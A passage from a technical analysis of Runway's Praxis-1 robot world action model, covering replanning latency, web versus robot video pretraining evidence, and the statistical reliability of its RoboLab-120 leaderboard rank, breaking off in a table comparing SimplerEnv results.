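$$(a_{t:t+H},\; o_{t+h}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, q_{\le t}, \ell, D)$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is a chunk of $H$ commands, $o_{t+h}$ is the scene $h$ steps ahead, $q_{\le t}$ is the robot's joint positions up to now, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $D$ is part of a demonstration that the robot should follow. The video network predicts one future moment and not a whole clip. A small action network reads the video network's features, as in X-World, and produces the commands. "Predicts video and actions together", the phrase that Runway uses for Praxis-1, would be a fair description of Any2Act too.

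Some models change method between training and use. Hugging Face's *FastWAM* describes a WAM that learns to predict video during training but produces actions directly when running on the robot. Presumably, learning to predict video improves the network even if it generates none later. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped some of the model's inputs and outputs during training, so users can choose whether a single checkpoint produces only actions or also predicts images, 3D shape and object features. The extra predictions make the model more successful but slower. OpenWAM supports joint, video-first, action-first and fully separate generation in one architecture.

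Runway's description of Praxis-1 does not make clear whether the robot has to wait for the predicted video. If the model can skip or shorten the video at run time, it could plan considerably faster than its size suggests.

### How long a plan may take

Spider's Web notes that the computing has to be fast enough to keep the robot from constantly stopping. The required speed depends on the command rate, which the article doesn't give. At an assumed 15 commands a second, a 1.6-second chunk holds 1.6 × 15 = 24 commands, one every 67 milliseconds.

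The simplest approach is to carry out all 24 actions, stop, take new images, and wait for the next chunk. If planning takes 0.4 seconds, the robot moves for 1.6 seconds and then waits for 0.4, which is a fifth of its time. That may be tolerable for a ball on a table, but objects on a conveyor belt keep moving during the pause.

A better approach is to start planning while the robot still has commands left. Gu and colleagues give the condition for avoiding a pause:

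$$T < \frac{P}{f}$$

where $T$ is the time that a new plan takes, $P$ is the number of commands left when planning starts, and $f$ is the number of commands per second. With six commands left at 15 a second, the new plan has to arrive within 400 milliseconds. X-World runs at 30 commands a second, so the same six commands last only 200 milliseconds. Its plans take 91 milliseconds, well within the limit. The model accounts for just 46 of those, and communication and other processing take up the rest, so a faster chip would cut only about half of the delay.

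Each Praxis-1 plan covers 1.6 seconds of motion, starting from when the cameras take the images it is based on. If the computer works on one plan at a time, it must finish each plan within about 0.8 seconds to keep the robot from pausing. Suppose planning takes one second. When the plan arrives, its first second of commands is already out of date, and only 0.6 seconds are still useful. The next plan takes another full second, so the robot runs out of commands and pauses for 0.4 seconds. If planning takes 0.8 seconds, the plan arrives with 0.8 seconds of commands left, just enough to last until the next one.

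Real systems can be much faster than that. Any2Act produces a two-second chunk of 60 commands in 180 milliseconds on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. It is fast partly because it processes the current images once per cycle and reuses the result in every denoising step. Praxis-1 may well be slower because it has 27 billion parameters, but it is hard to estimate by how much without knowing how many of them are active and how many denoising steps it uses.

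If a plan takes less than 0.8 seconds, the developer can choose how often to replan. The following table assumes 15 commands a second, 24 commands to a chunk and 0.4 seconds per plan:

| Commands carried out per plan | Age of the images when the last command ends | Time in motion if the robot waits for each plan | Time in motion if planning overlaps with movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 seconds | 50% | 100% |
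| 12 | 1.2 seconds | 67% | 100% |
| 18 | 1.6 seconds | 75% | 100% |
| 24 | 2.0 seconds | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row has no overlap because, to use all 24 commands, the robot has to be standing still when the cameras take the images. If it were moving, the first few commands would be out of date by the time they arrived.

The longer the robot waits to replan, the older the images it acts on. Suppose someone nudges the tennis ball just after the cameras capture their images, and it rolls away at 10 centimetres a second. If the robot replans every six commands, the ball can roll about 8 centimetres, slightly more than its own width, before the robot stops following the old plan. If the robot carries out all 24 commands first, the ball can roll 20 centimetres, and the gripper will miss it. Even if the ball stays still, the later commands in a chunk depend on a longer forecast, so small errors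 have more time to add up.

Replanning early takes more computation. In the top row, the computer must run continuously to keep the robot moving, and 18 of the 24 commands in each chunk go unused. In the third row, it runs only a third of the time, which would free it for other jobs or allow a cheaper chip.

Frequent replanning can also make the robot switch between conflicting plans. One plan may take the gripper round the mug on the left, while the next, generated from fresh noise and a slightly different image, takes it round on the right. Switching halfway produces a jerk or a collision with the mug. X-World reduces this problem by giving the action network a noise-free copy of the commands the robot is already committed to. The network generates only the commands that follow, so the new plan has to continue from the old one. Gu and colleagues train for this by leaving up to eight commands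 at the start of a chunk free of noise.

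## Web video against robot video as training data

Runway expects that ordinary video can teach a robot policy most of what it needs, and its September announcement supports this with one experiment. Runway pretrained models on 10 to 1,000 hours of either web video or video of teleoperated robots. It then fine-tuned them and measured how far an object ended up from where the robot should have put it. After 1,000 hours of pretraining, the average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video.

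Runway titles the chart "Web video matches teleop robot video" and says policies improve as it scales up third-person video, the kind a bystander films. It concludes that the bottleneck is now "how much general video a model can train on". The near-tie is encouraging for anyone without many robots, but it only weakly supports that conclusion.

### What the 16 centimetres mean

Placement error is a distance. If $x_i$ is where the object ends up in attempt $i$ and $g_i$ is the target, the error is

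$$e_i = \lVert x_i - g_i \rVert$$

and the chart shows the average over all attempts. An error of 16 cm is more than twice the width of a tennis ball. A robot that aims for the middle of a 30 cm box and misses by 16 cm to one side drops the ball on the table.

These models are too inaccurate to deploy, but they were presumably trained just for the comparison. The chart labels both kinds "from scratch", which normally means that training starts from random weights rather than an existing model. That makes the comparison fairer, because if Runway had started from one of its own video generators, even the "robot video" model would already have seen a huge amount of web footage.

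The drawback is that models trained from scratch on 1,000 hours may behave quite differently from a large pretrained one. Stanford's *OpenWAM* gives an idea of the gap. On a set of long simulated tasks, a policy that began with random weights succeeded 20.0% of the time, and one that began as a general video model succeeded 68.4% of the time. (This is also good evidence for Runway's broader view that general video helps.)

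The comparison also seems to leave out the most valuable part of the robot data, the operators' commands. The chart measures both kinds of data in hours of video, so the models apparently learned only from the images during pretraining. At most, the experiment shows that robot video is no better than other video.

### Why the tie is weak evidence of equality

The error bars in Runway's chart extend one standard error either side of each average. The standard error of the mean (SEM) estimates how much an average would vary if someone repeated the test with a fresh set of attempts:

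$$\text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual errors and $n$ is the number of measurements, which Runway gives as 93 "evaluation pairs". The announcement's text doesn't give the size of the bars, so suppose, for example, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The SEM is then 10 / √93, or about 1.04 cm. A bar extending one SEM either side of the measured average captures the true average about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

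For the difference between the two models, the uncertainties combine. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval is

$$0.1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1.04^2 + 1.04^2} \approx 0.1 \pm 2.9 \text{ cm}$$

So under this assumption, robot video could be 3.0 cm better than web video, or 2.8 cm worse. Runway correctly says in its caption that differences smaller than a bar are not significant. But that only means the test didn't detect a difference between the two. A test with five attempts would show no significant difference in almost any comparison.

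With a hidden gap of 3 cm, the choice between web and robot video could affect the error nearly as much as a hundredfold increase in video. The highest mark on the chart's vertical axis is 20 cm, so if the 10-hour models fit below it, that increase reduced the error by about 4 cm at most.

To show that the two are practically equal, Runway would need to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 1 cm, and then show that the plausible range for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within 1 cm of zero. With the same assumed spread and an observed difference of 0.1 cm, this would take about 670 attempts per model, seven times as many as Runway reports.

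Matching the attempts could reduce that number. If both models start from the same 93 positions, Runway can subtract one model's error from the other's at each position, which cancels out much of the variation between easy and hard positions. The announcement doesn't define "evaluation pairs", which might mean attempts matched this way or pairs of starting and target positions.

More attempts wouldn't account for chance differences between training runs, though. Two models trained on the same 1,000 hours from different random weights will perform somewhat differently, and error bars calculated over evaluation pairs don't include that variation. The Stanford team trained each of its policies three times for this reason. Runway doesn't say in its announcement how many models each point is based on.

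Runway's strategy doesn't require web video to be as useful per hour as robot video. Even if an hour of web video helped only as much as half an hour of robot video, web video would still be the better choice because it is much easier to get. The more important question is whether adding web video keeps helping at amounts far larger than the supply of robot recordings.

### Is general video the bottleneck?

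Runway reports varying the amount and type of pretraining video, but it reports no results for more fine-tuning data or a larger model. The experiment therefore can't show whether more video would help more than either of those. Video is the bottleneck only if more of it would help more than anything else would.

The gain from video also looks small. If the error fell from 20 cm to 16 cm between 10 and 1,000 hours, each tenfold increase removed 2 cm. At that rate, the error would be 12 cm at 100,000 hours and 4 cm at a billion. This is a crude extrapolation, and larger models might well make better use of the footage. Still, gains this small are a reason to look for other ways to improve the policy.

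Placement error makes the practical benefit harder to judge. One policy might leave the object 3 cm from the target in 80% of attempts and 68 cm away in the rest, while another misses by 16 cm every time. Both average 16 cm, but if success means landing within 5 cm, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second never does. Measuring distance is still useful in an experiment like this because it can show improvement between policies that would all have success rates close to zero.

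Runway's comparison also stopped at 1,000 hours. Robot datasets are already larger than that, so Runway tested web video at the scale where its advantage is smallest. Two other groups have used far more data, and their results mostly support Runway's conclusion.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, pretrained world action models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, then gave each the same robot training. Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the hours:

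$$\text{success} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10}(\text{hours})$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The benefit carried over to real robots. When the team changed the tablecloth and the lighting, average success on four tasks was 67.5% with the full 50,000 hours and 2.5% without any human video.

Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on up to a million hours of first-person video. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, DYNA-2's overall score on 14 tasks, after further training on robot data, was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The last 900,000 hours added eight points to the overall score. Success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90% with a million, so a modest average gain can hide a skill that appears suddenly.

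The improvement therefore continues past 1,000 hours, but both groups used first-person footage, in which the hands are close to the camera, rather than general video in Runway's sense. Ma, Li and colleagues also used estimates of where each hand was and how far it had opened. They began with 104,289 hours and discarded more than half, including clips in which the hands were out of view, the motion estimates jumped about or little happened. Their study strongly supports learning from people, but they also found that success rose faster when additional hours brought new tasks and scenes than when they only added more of the same.

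### What plain video leaves out

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by NVIDIA researchers, reports a more awkward result for Runway. DreamDojo is a world model for robots, like GWM Robotics. The team pretrained it on 44,711 hours of first-person human video, nearly all of it crowdsourced, and then trained it further on robot recordings.

Before the full training run, DreamDojo tested four ways of using human video. The first version skipped it, the second only learned to predict the next frames, and the third also received latent actions inferred from the footage. The fourth, meant as an ideal case, used hand motion measured with special equipment. To infer latent actions, a network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, then has to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Because 32 numbers are too few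 to store a picture, they mostly capture the movement.

All the versions then got the same training on recordings of a GR-1 humanoid, and the team compared their predictions with real video of the robot handling unfamiliar objects. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. A higher score means the predicted pixels match the real ones more closely.

| Pretraining on human video | Score after lab videos (55 hours) | Score after EgoDex videos (829 hours) |
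|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video only | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with measured hand motion | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Plain video helped a little in the first test and not at all in the second. Latent actions gave at least three quarters of the benefit of measured hand motion. Gao and colleagues explain that a model trained on plain video doesn't learn which changes in the scene the movement caused, so it later responds less well to a robot's commands.

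This doesn't refute Runway's result, because the two setups differ. Runway trained its models from scratch, while DreamDojo started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing NVIDIA video model that may already have learned most of what it could from plain footage. DreamDojo is also a simulator rather than a policy. But Runway has large pretrained video models of its own, so DreamDojo's starting point may be closer to Runway's real situation than Runway's own experiment is.

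The team's comparison of data mixtures is also hard to reconcile with the idea that hours of video are the bottleneck. Across four tests, pretraining on the 55 hours of lab video raised the score by 0.28 to 0.35 decibels. Adding the other 44,656 hours raised it by only another 0.10 to 0.15. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the larger collection, because every mixture had the same number of training steps and drew equally from each dataset. Pixel scores may also fail to reflect improvements that people notice. Twelve volunteers compared videos of unfamiliar scenes, and in 62.5% of comparisons they found the physics more convincing in the smaller DreamDojo model's videos than in those from Cosmos-Predict2.5 without pretraining on the human video.

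DreamDojo's predictions are good enough to help with control. In a fruit-packing task, the team generated proposed movements with five versions of a policy, predicted the result of each with DreamDojo and used another model to pick the best. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing a proposal at random. DreamDojo can also be used to evaluate policies. Their simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.995, although the simulated rates were often too high. Both results came after DreamDojo was trained on recordings of the particular robot.

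### What robot footage adds

Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), who developed LingBot-Video, argue in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* that general video is not enough. They say ordinary video generators suit robots poorly because their makers optimise them for attractive pictures. A viewer may not mind if a cup passes slightly through a finger, but a robot can't hold a cup that way. The paper adds that internet footage contains few robots and little precise information about contact.

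The robotics company Robbyant trains its model on internet video plus more than 70,000 hours of robot manipulation, navigation and first-person footage. Late in pretraining, the team filters the general video strictly for quality but keeps almost all of the robot-related material, which then makes up a larger share of the data. Further training rewards physically plausible motion and completed tasks, among other things.

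LingBot-Video scored 0.620 on RBench, a test of generated robot videos, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 at 0.581. On Physics-IQ Verified, which compares generated video with real physics experiments, it scored 40.4 to Cosmos 3's 39.5. These results don't establish that the robot footage was responsible for the higher scores, because the main comparisons include no version trained without it, and the team also changed the architecture and the rewards. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, reached 0.607 on RBench, and Seedance 1.5 pro scored 0.577 on the manipulation tasks to LingBot-Video's 0.578. Both tests evaluate only video, so they don't show whether a policy built on LingBot-Video would move a robot better.

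Stanford's *OpenWAM* tests robot control. Its developers trained a general video model on 14,640 more hours of mostly robot footage, without any commands. The video-first method then reached 97.8% on the long simulated tasks, and a version that predicts video and actions jointly, as Praxis-1 does, rose from 62.2% to 96.6%. This large jump suggests that general and robot footage aren't interchangeable, since the model had already been trained on so much general video. But the team also changed how the model attends to past frames, and it didn't try adding 14,640 hours of general video instead. About half of the added footage was synthetic, which is far cheaper to produce than teleoperated footage.

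The closest match to Runway's equal-hours design is a separate project by Wang, Huang and colleagues, also called *OpenWAM*. According to its *pretrain_robot_only* model card, every model in the comparison trained on 600 hours of data, split in different proportions between first-person human video and robot recordings. Human video helped policies cope with a wider range of scenes, while robot recordings taught them movements that a robot can carry out. Training on both worked best. XPENG's robotics team similarly combined human and robot data in *XPACE* (2026), training a humanoid on sources ranging from unlabelled first-person video to teleoperation. The robot learned some skills that appeared only in the human recordings.

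In real-robot tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot training data raised average success on 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no fine-tuning on any of the tasks. This supports Runway's belief that video of people can teach robots things that robot data misses. However, without task-specific training, the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time.

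Runway presents video pretraining as a head start before fine-tuning, and Dyna Robotics says that DYNA-2 needs "just hours of local fine-tuning" for new tasks. The amount of robot data can be small, but its content matters a great deal. The Stanford team showed this by keeping a video predictor fixed and changing only the training data for the inverse dynamics model, which turns predicted video into commands. With just under two hours of successful simulated demonstrations, the system succeeded in 44.5% of attempts at four new tasks. After the team added 57 hours of the simulated robot trying altered movements, including failures, success rose to 94.0%.

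Two of the tasks involved turning on a stove and putting a pan on it. Both versions turned on the stove every time. The version trained only on demonstrations put the pan on the stove in 4 of 100 attempts, and the other did so in 95. Near the pan, their average deviations from the intended path were 1.0 cm and 0.5 cm respectively, a difference probably far too small for Runway's 93 evaluation pairs to detect. Both versions used video predictions from the same model, so the bottleneck there was robot data.

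## The RoboLab-120 benchmark in simulation

Runway's main published evidence for the finished Praxis-1 is its score on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks from NVIDIA. Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 episodes, or 46.2%, and ranks fifth on the benchmark's leaderboard. Runway calls it the top-performing world action model there, which is consistent with its rank because NVIDIA classes the four entries above it as other kinds of system. However, its lead over the next world action model is small enough that it could be due to chance.

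### What the robot has to do

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) keep training and testing separate to try to prevent the memorisation that inflates scores on many simulated tests. The policies in their paper learned to control the arm from recordings of a real robot and ran in the simulator only during testing.

The simulated robot copies DROID, a real robot with an open design. It has a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm, a two-fingered gripper, one camera beside the table and another on the wrist. The team placed the simulated cameras as close as possible to their real positions, since a policy trained on DROID recordings would otherwise get an unfamiliar view. The policy outputs seven joint positions and a command to open or close the gripper.

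Nearly all the tasks involve picking things up and putting them somewhere. The average scene contains nine objects, so the robot also has to find the right one. Each task comes in three wordings. For example, the default instruction might be "Put the onion in the wood bowl". The vague version calls the onion a vegetable, and the specific version is an instruction to place the round onion inside the bowl.

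The wording of the instructions matters a lot. π0.5, the best policy in the original paper, succeeded 28.0% of the time with default instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. In an example on the project's website, a robot took 8.9 seconds when told to "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds when told to "Take the bananas out". It never finished when told to "Empty the grey bin". Praxis-1's score of 46.2% is for the default wording, which the leaderboard uses for its main ranking.

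The benchmark grades difficulty with a formula:

$$D = N_{\text{subtasks}} + \max(w_{\text{skill}})$$

$N_{\text{subtasks}}$ is the number of steps, and $w_{\text{skill}}$ is a weight for the hardest skill the task needs. Recognising an object has a weight of 0, spatial reasoning 1, procedural reasoning such as stacking 2, and turning an object over 3. Tasks with a total score of up to 2 are simple, those with 3 or 4 are moderate, and the rest are complex. Putting the onion in the bowl scores 1 + 0 = 1, so it is simple. Setting a single mug upright would score 1 + 3 = 4, and a three-step stacking task would score 3 + 2 = 5.

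The leaderboard has 64 simple, 39 moderate and 17 complex tasks. (The paper's text gives 65, 38 and 18, but those add up to 121.)

The formula doesn't account for how hard the objects are to grip. π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time on tasks with seven subtasks, but never on slightly shorter or longer ones. Yang and colleagues trace this to a task in which the robot drops cubes and blocks into a bin. Cubes are easy to grasp, and the robot can take them in any order.

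### What counts as success

Software determines whether an episode succeeded by checking whether the objects ended up where the instruction requires. This is cheaper and more consistent than the human grading that Runway used to test GWM Robotics, but it can miss things that a person would notice. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes an episode that counted as a success because the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed, even though it also put in an orange.

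A robot that picks up the right object but drops it just short of the bin fails the task, just as one that never moves does. The benchmark therefore has a second score that gives partial credit for grasping an object, carrying it over the target and releasing it. π0.5 completed only 13.5% of the complex tasks but earned 44% of the available credit on them, so it often completed part of a task. The leaderboard gives no partial score for Praxis-1, so it is unclear how many of its 645 failures were near misses.

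### Training data and entry to the leaderboard

Yang and colleagues say RoboLab-120 is designed for policies trained on real-world data, with no training in simulation. The leaderboard doesn't include this as a rule or list what each entrant trained on.

A rule would be useful because practice in simulation can help even when the scenes are different. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that after training in LIBERO, an older set of simulated tasks, a model's success rate rose from 5.2% to 28.6% on RoboLab's simple tasks and from 7.7% to 19.5% on its moderate tasks. The DROID recordings also overlap with the test, since 68 of the benchmark's 99 object words appear in the DROID data.

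According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay on a robotics blog, NVIDIA's staff ran every evaluation earlier in 2026. The essay calls this "in many ways the gold standard", since a company can't submit its own most flattering run. This kept the list of entrants short. The list has since grown to 21, and it is unclear whether NVIDIA still runs all the tests. By December 5, 2026, NVIDIA had paused submissions while it revised the process. NVIDIA has an interest in the results because it enters its own models and has invested in Runway, though its best entry ranks below Praxis-1.

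### Fifth place, and first among world action models

NVIDIA's leaderboard stood as follows on December 5, 2026. The table leaves out most entries below Praxis-1.

| Rank | Entry | NVIDIA's label | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agentic LM | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic LM | 57.1% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
| 3 | Lakeside | LWM | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
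| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9% | 49.1% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| 8 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | WAM | 36.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |

In the top two entries, a general-purpose language model operates the robot as an agent. SenseNova-RoboRSI uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), the paper on AMP1, reports 82.8% with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, slightly below the leaderboard's figure. A similar system called Astranomy scored only 25.3% with Opus 5.5 on a 30-task subset, so the software around the language model evidently matters a great deal.

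These results are not directly comparable with Praxis-1's. AMP1 receives depth measurements as well as ordinary images. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which reports the same 57.1% for GPT-6 Astra, states that the systems in its table are not matched for compute.

Still, AMP1's result shows that the simulated arm can do most of these tasks, so flaws in the benchmark can't explain most of Praxis-1's failures. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* attributes most of AMP1's remaining failures to such flaws. If that is right, the best system is already close to the maximum achievable score on a test where the best policy in the April paper scored 28.0%.

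Lakeside complicates Runway's claim a little. The leaderboard doesn't spell out "LWM", but the last two letters presumably stand for "world model". NVIDIA's broad definition of a world action model covers policies built on a pretrained world model, so Lakeside might qualify and would then be the leader. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* puts Lakeside in a separate category, as Runway does.

Runway also says that Praxis-1 "outperforms every open-weight VLA". BiMind v0.5, a VLA, scored three points higher, so the claim can be true only if BiMind's weights are not open. The leaderboard doesn't show whether they are.

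Runway's choice of comparisons is more misleading than either claim. The "RoboLab-120 Leaderboard" table in its announcement compares Praxis-1 with only FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos3 Nano and π0.5, which would make a reader who saw nothing else think Praxis-1 was first overall. The leaderboard probably had at least three stronger entries by then, since *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* lists results of 57.1%, 51.0% and 49.2% from a time when the best WAM still had 42.9%.

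Praxis-1 is also the largest entry with a listed size, at 27.3 billion parameters. Lakeside has 5 billion and BiMind v0.5 has 8 billion, so size alone doesn't guarantee the top score on this benchmark.

### Better on the harder tasks

Praxis-1 completed 300 of 640 simple episodes, 187 of 390 moderate ones and 68 of 170 complex ones. FLUX 3 Action completed 314, 153 and 48. FLUX 3 Action led by 14 episodes on the simple tasks, but Praxis-1 led by 34 on the moderate tasks and 20 on the complex ones, which put it 40 ahead overall.

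Praxis-1's success rate falls by only 7 points from simple to complex tasks, compared with 21 for FLUX 3 Action and 19 for BiMind v0.5. This is the most encouraging part of its result, because useful work tends to take several steps. The cause is hard to identify from the leaderboard. Predicting video might help a policy keep track of a longer task, but FLUX 3 Action predicts video too, and the two models also differ in size and training.

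The weak result on simple tasks is odd, because a policy that finishes 40% of the complex tasks should be able to put an onion in a bowl more than half the time. Perhaps the simple group includes many objects that are awkward to grip, which the difficulty formula would not account for.

The leaderboard also groups tasks by the skills they need, and one task can appear in several groups. Praxis-1 succeeded in 207 of 420 episodes that tested relations such as "left of" or counting (49.3%), 88 of 220 that tested procedures such as stacking (40.0%), and 322 of 840 that tested recognition of colour, size or type of object (38.3%). FLUX 3 Action had almost the same result on relations, with 208 successes, and was a few points behind on the other two. BiMind v0.5 and π0.5 are both VLAs, but BiMind reached 58.6% on relations and π0.5 only 33.8%, so the results give mixed support to the idea that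 VLAs are better with language.

Praxis-1 also moves smoothly. NVIDIA measures smoothness with SPARC, which analyses how the gripper's speed varies over time and gives values closer to zero for smoother motion. Praxis-1 scored −4.87, the fourth-best result, against −5.37 for FLUX 3 Action and −8.34 for π0.5. Its gripper moved a little more slowly than FLUX 3 Action's, averaging 6.7 centimetres a second against 7.4.

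### How much of the lead could be luck

For a success rate, if the attempts are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of attempts. For Praxis-1 this gives √(0.4625 × 0.5375 / 1,200), or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 43.4% to 49.1%.

NVIDIA recommends a slightly different calculation, the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. It is safer for small samples or success rates near 0 or 100%. With 63 successes in 70 attempts, it gives an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. For Praxis-1, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

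The lead over FLUX 3 Action is 40 episodes, or 3.3 points. The standard errors of the two models combine:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for Praxis-1's lead runs from about −0.6 to 7.3 points. Praxis-1 is probably better, but two equally good models could also produce a result like this.

However, the attempts aren't independent, because each model tried every task ten times. As an extreme example, suppose a policy always succeeds at 55 of the tasks and always fails at the other 65. Running the benchmark again would give the same score, so there is no uncertainty about how the policy does on these tasks. But the 1,200 attempts would be no more useful than 120 for predicting how it does on other tasks, because the nine repeats of each task add no information.

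Real policies fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how alike the attempts at one task are with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if the choice of task makes no difference and 1 if all ten attempts always end the same way. When the aim is to predict performance on new tasks of the same kind, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

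with $m = 10$ attempts per task.

*ARC* (2026), a paper on another method for robot policies, gives a hint of how large $\rho$ might be. It lists FLUX 3 Action at 42.9 ± 5.7, about twice the margin of 2.8 that independent attempts would give. It is unclear what the ± measures, but if it is a 95% interval that allows for repeated tasks, $\rho$ is about 0.35. At that value, Praxis-1's standard error for new tasks would be 2.9 points, and its interval would widen to 40.5–52.0%.

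The comparison between the two models is less uncertain than that suggests, because their attempts are matched by task. The following table assumes $\rho = 0.35$ in every row except the first:

| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 2.0 points | −0.6 to 7.3 |
| Both models repeat the same 120 tasks | 1.6 points | 0.1 to 6.5 |
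| New tasks; the models' success rates on each task have a correlation of 0.6 | 2.9 points | −2.4 to 9.0 |
| New tasks; no correlation between the models | 4.1 points | −4.8 to 11.4 |

The second row has the narrowest interval because the tasks' difficulty stays the same when the models repeat them. The simple formula wrongly treats differences in difficulty as chance. Praxis-1 therefore probably beats FLUX 3 Action on these tasks, although the interval only just excludes zero and depends on a guess about $\rho$. The evidence that it would win on another 120 tasks is much weaker.

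These assumptions would be unnecessary with the results for each task. The standard error for new tasks would then be the standard deviation of the 120 per-task differences between the models, divided by √120.

More attempts per task would only partly reduce the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. Under the same assumptions, 100 attempts would cut the standard error in the second row from 1.6 points to about 0.5, but in the third row only from 2.9 to 2.5. NVIDIA would have to add tasks to find out which model is better at tabletop work in general.

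Praxis-1's larger leads, 9.5 points over Cosmos3 Nano and 18.3 over π0.5, are much more reliable, and luck could explain them only under very different assumptions. Praxis-1 trails BiMind v0.5 by only 2.9 points, so that ordering is as uncertain as its lead over FLUX 3 Action. The leaderboard marks some ties, but apparently only where scores are less than a point apart, so separate ranks don't imply a reliable difference.

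The breakdown by difficulty needs even more caution. Praxis-1 led FLUX 3 Action by 11.8 points on complex tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 21.8 if the attempts are independent. But there are only 17 complex tasks, and the gap of 20 episodes could come from just two tasks at which Praxis-1 always succeeded and FLUX 3 Action always failed.

### Whether the ranking carries over to real robots

Yang and colleagues compared their results with RoboArena, which tests policies on real DROID robots. Four policies had scores on both benchmarks, which ranked them in the same order. That is good evidence that the simulator measures something real, although the rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24. The scores matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.68. RoboArena scores are Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so they can't show whether a score of 46% in the simulator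 would also be 46% on a real robot.

The tasks use rigid objects, with no cloth, cables or bags, and few need precise control of force. The standard scenes also keep the cameras in the usual positions for a DROID policy. When Yang and colleagues moved the wrist camera in two simple tasks, π0.5's success rate was 60%, compared with 90% or more under changes in lighting. They did not test Praxis-1 this way, so a lab that mounts its wrist camera differently has reason to test the model before relying on the leaderboard score.

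## Tests on a simulated Google robot and a real Franka arm

RoboLab-120 tests one type of arm, and only in simulation. Two smaller tests of Praxis-1 used a simulated Google robot and a physical Franka FR3 arm. After fine-tuning on data from Google's RT-1 robot, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on SimplerEnv, another set of simulated tasks, compared with 52.4% for Google's original RT-1 policy. On the Franka arm, it completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks, compared with 80 for FLUX 3 Action. But RT-1 is an old policy, and the lead on the Franka arm is small enough to be due to chance.

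### How SimplerEnv copies a real test

Even a skilled policy trained on recordings of a real robot often fails in an ordinary simulator, because the images look artificial and the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues built SimplerEnv to reduce both problems (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024).

They matched the arm by replaying commands from real recordings in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed almost the same path. They matched the picture by using a photograph of the real room as a backdrop and simulating only the robot and the things it handles. They call this setup visual matching. Their other setup, variant aggregation, uses no photograph and averages a policy's success over many simulated versions of the scene, with different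 lighting, tabletops, backgrounds and clutter.

The Google robot in SimplerEnv has wheels, one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera in its head. Its tasks are to pick up a Coke can, move one object next to another, open or close a drawer, and open the top drawer and put an apple inside.

Li, Hsu and colleagues ran the same policies on the real robot and in the simulator. With visual matching, real and simulated success had a correlation of 0.98 for the can task and 0.86 for moving one object next to another. These correlations come from only six policies, three of which were the same RT-1 network at different stages of training. One of the three had barely been trained and failed at nearly everything in both settings, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The paper also introduced MMRV, the ranking measure that Runway's team later used for GWM Robotics.

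The success rates themselves match less well. The table gives the real and simulated results for the fully trained RT-1, along with simulated results for CogACT, a VLA from 2024:

| Task | RT-1, real robot | RT-1, visual matching | CogACT, visual matching |
|---|---|---|---|
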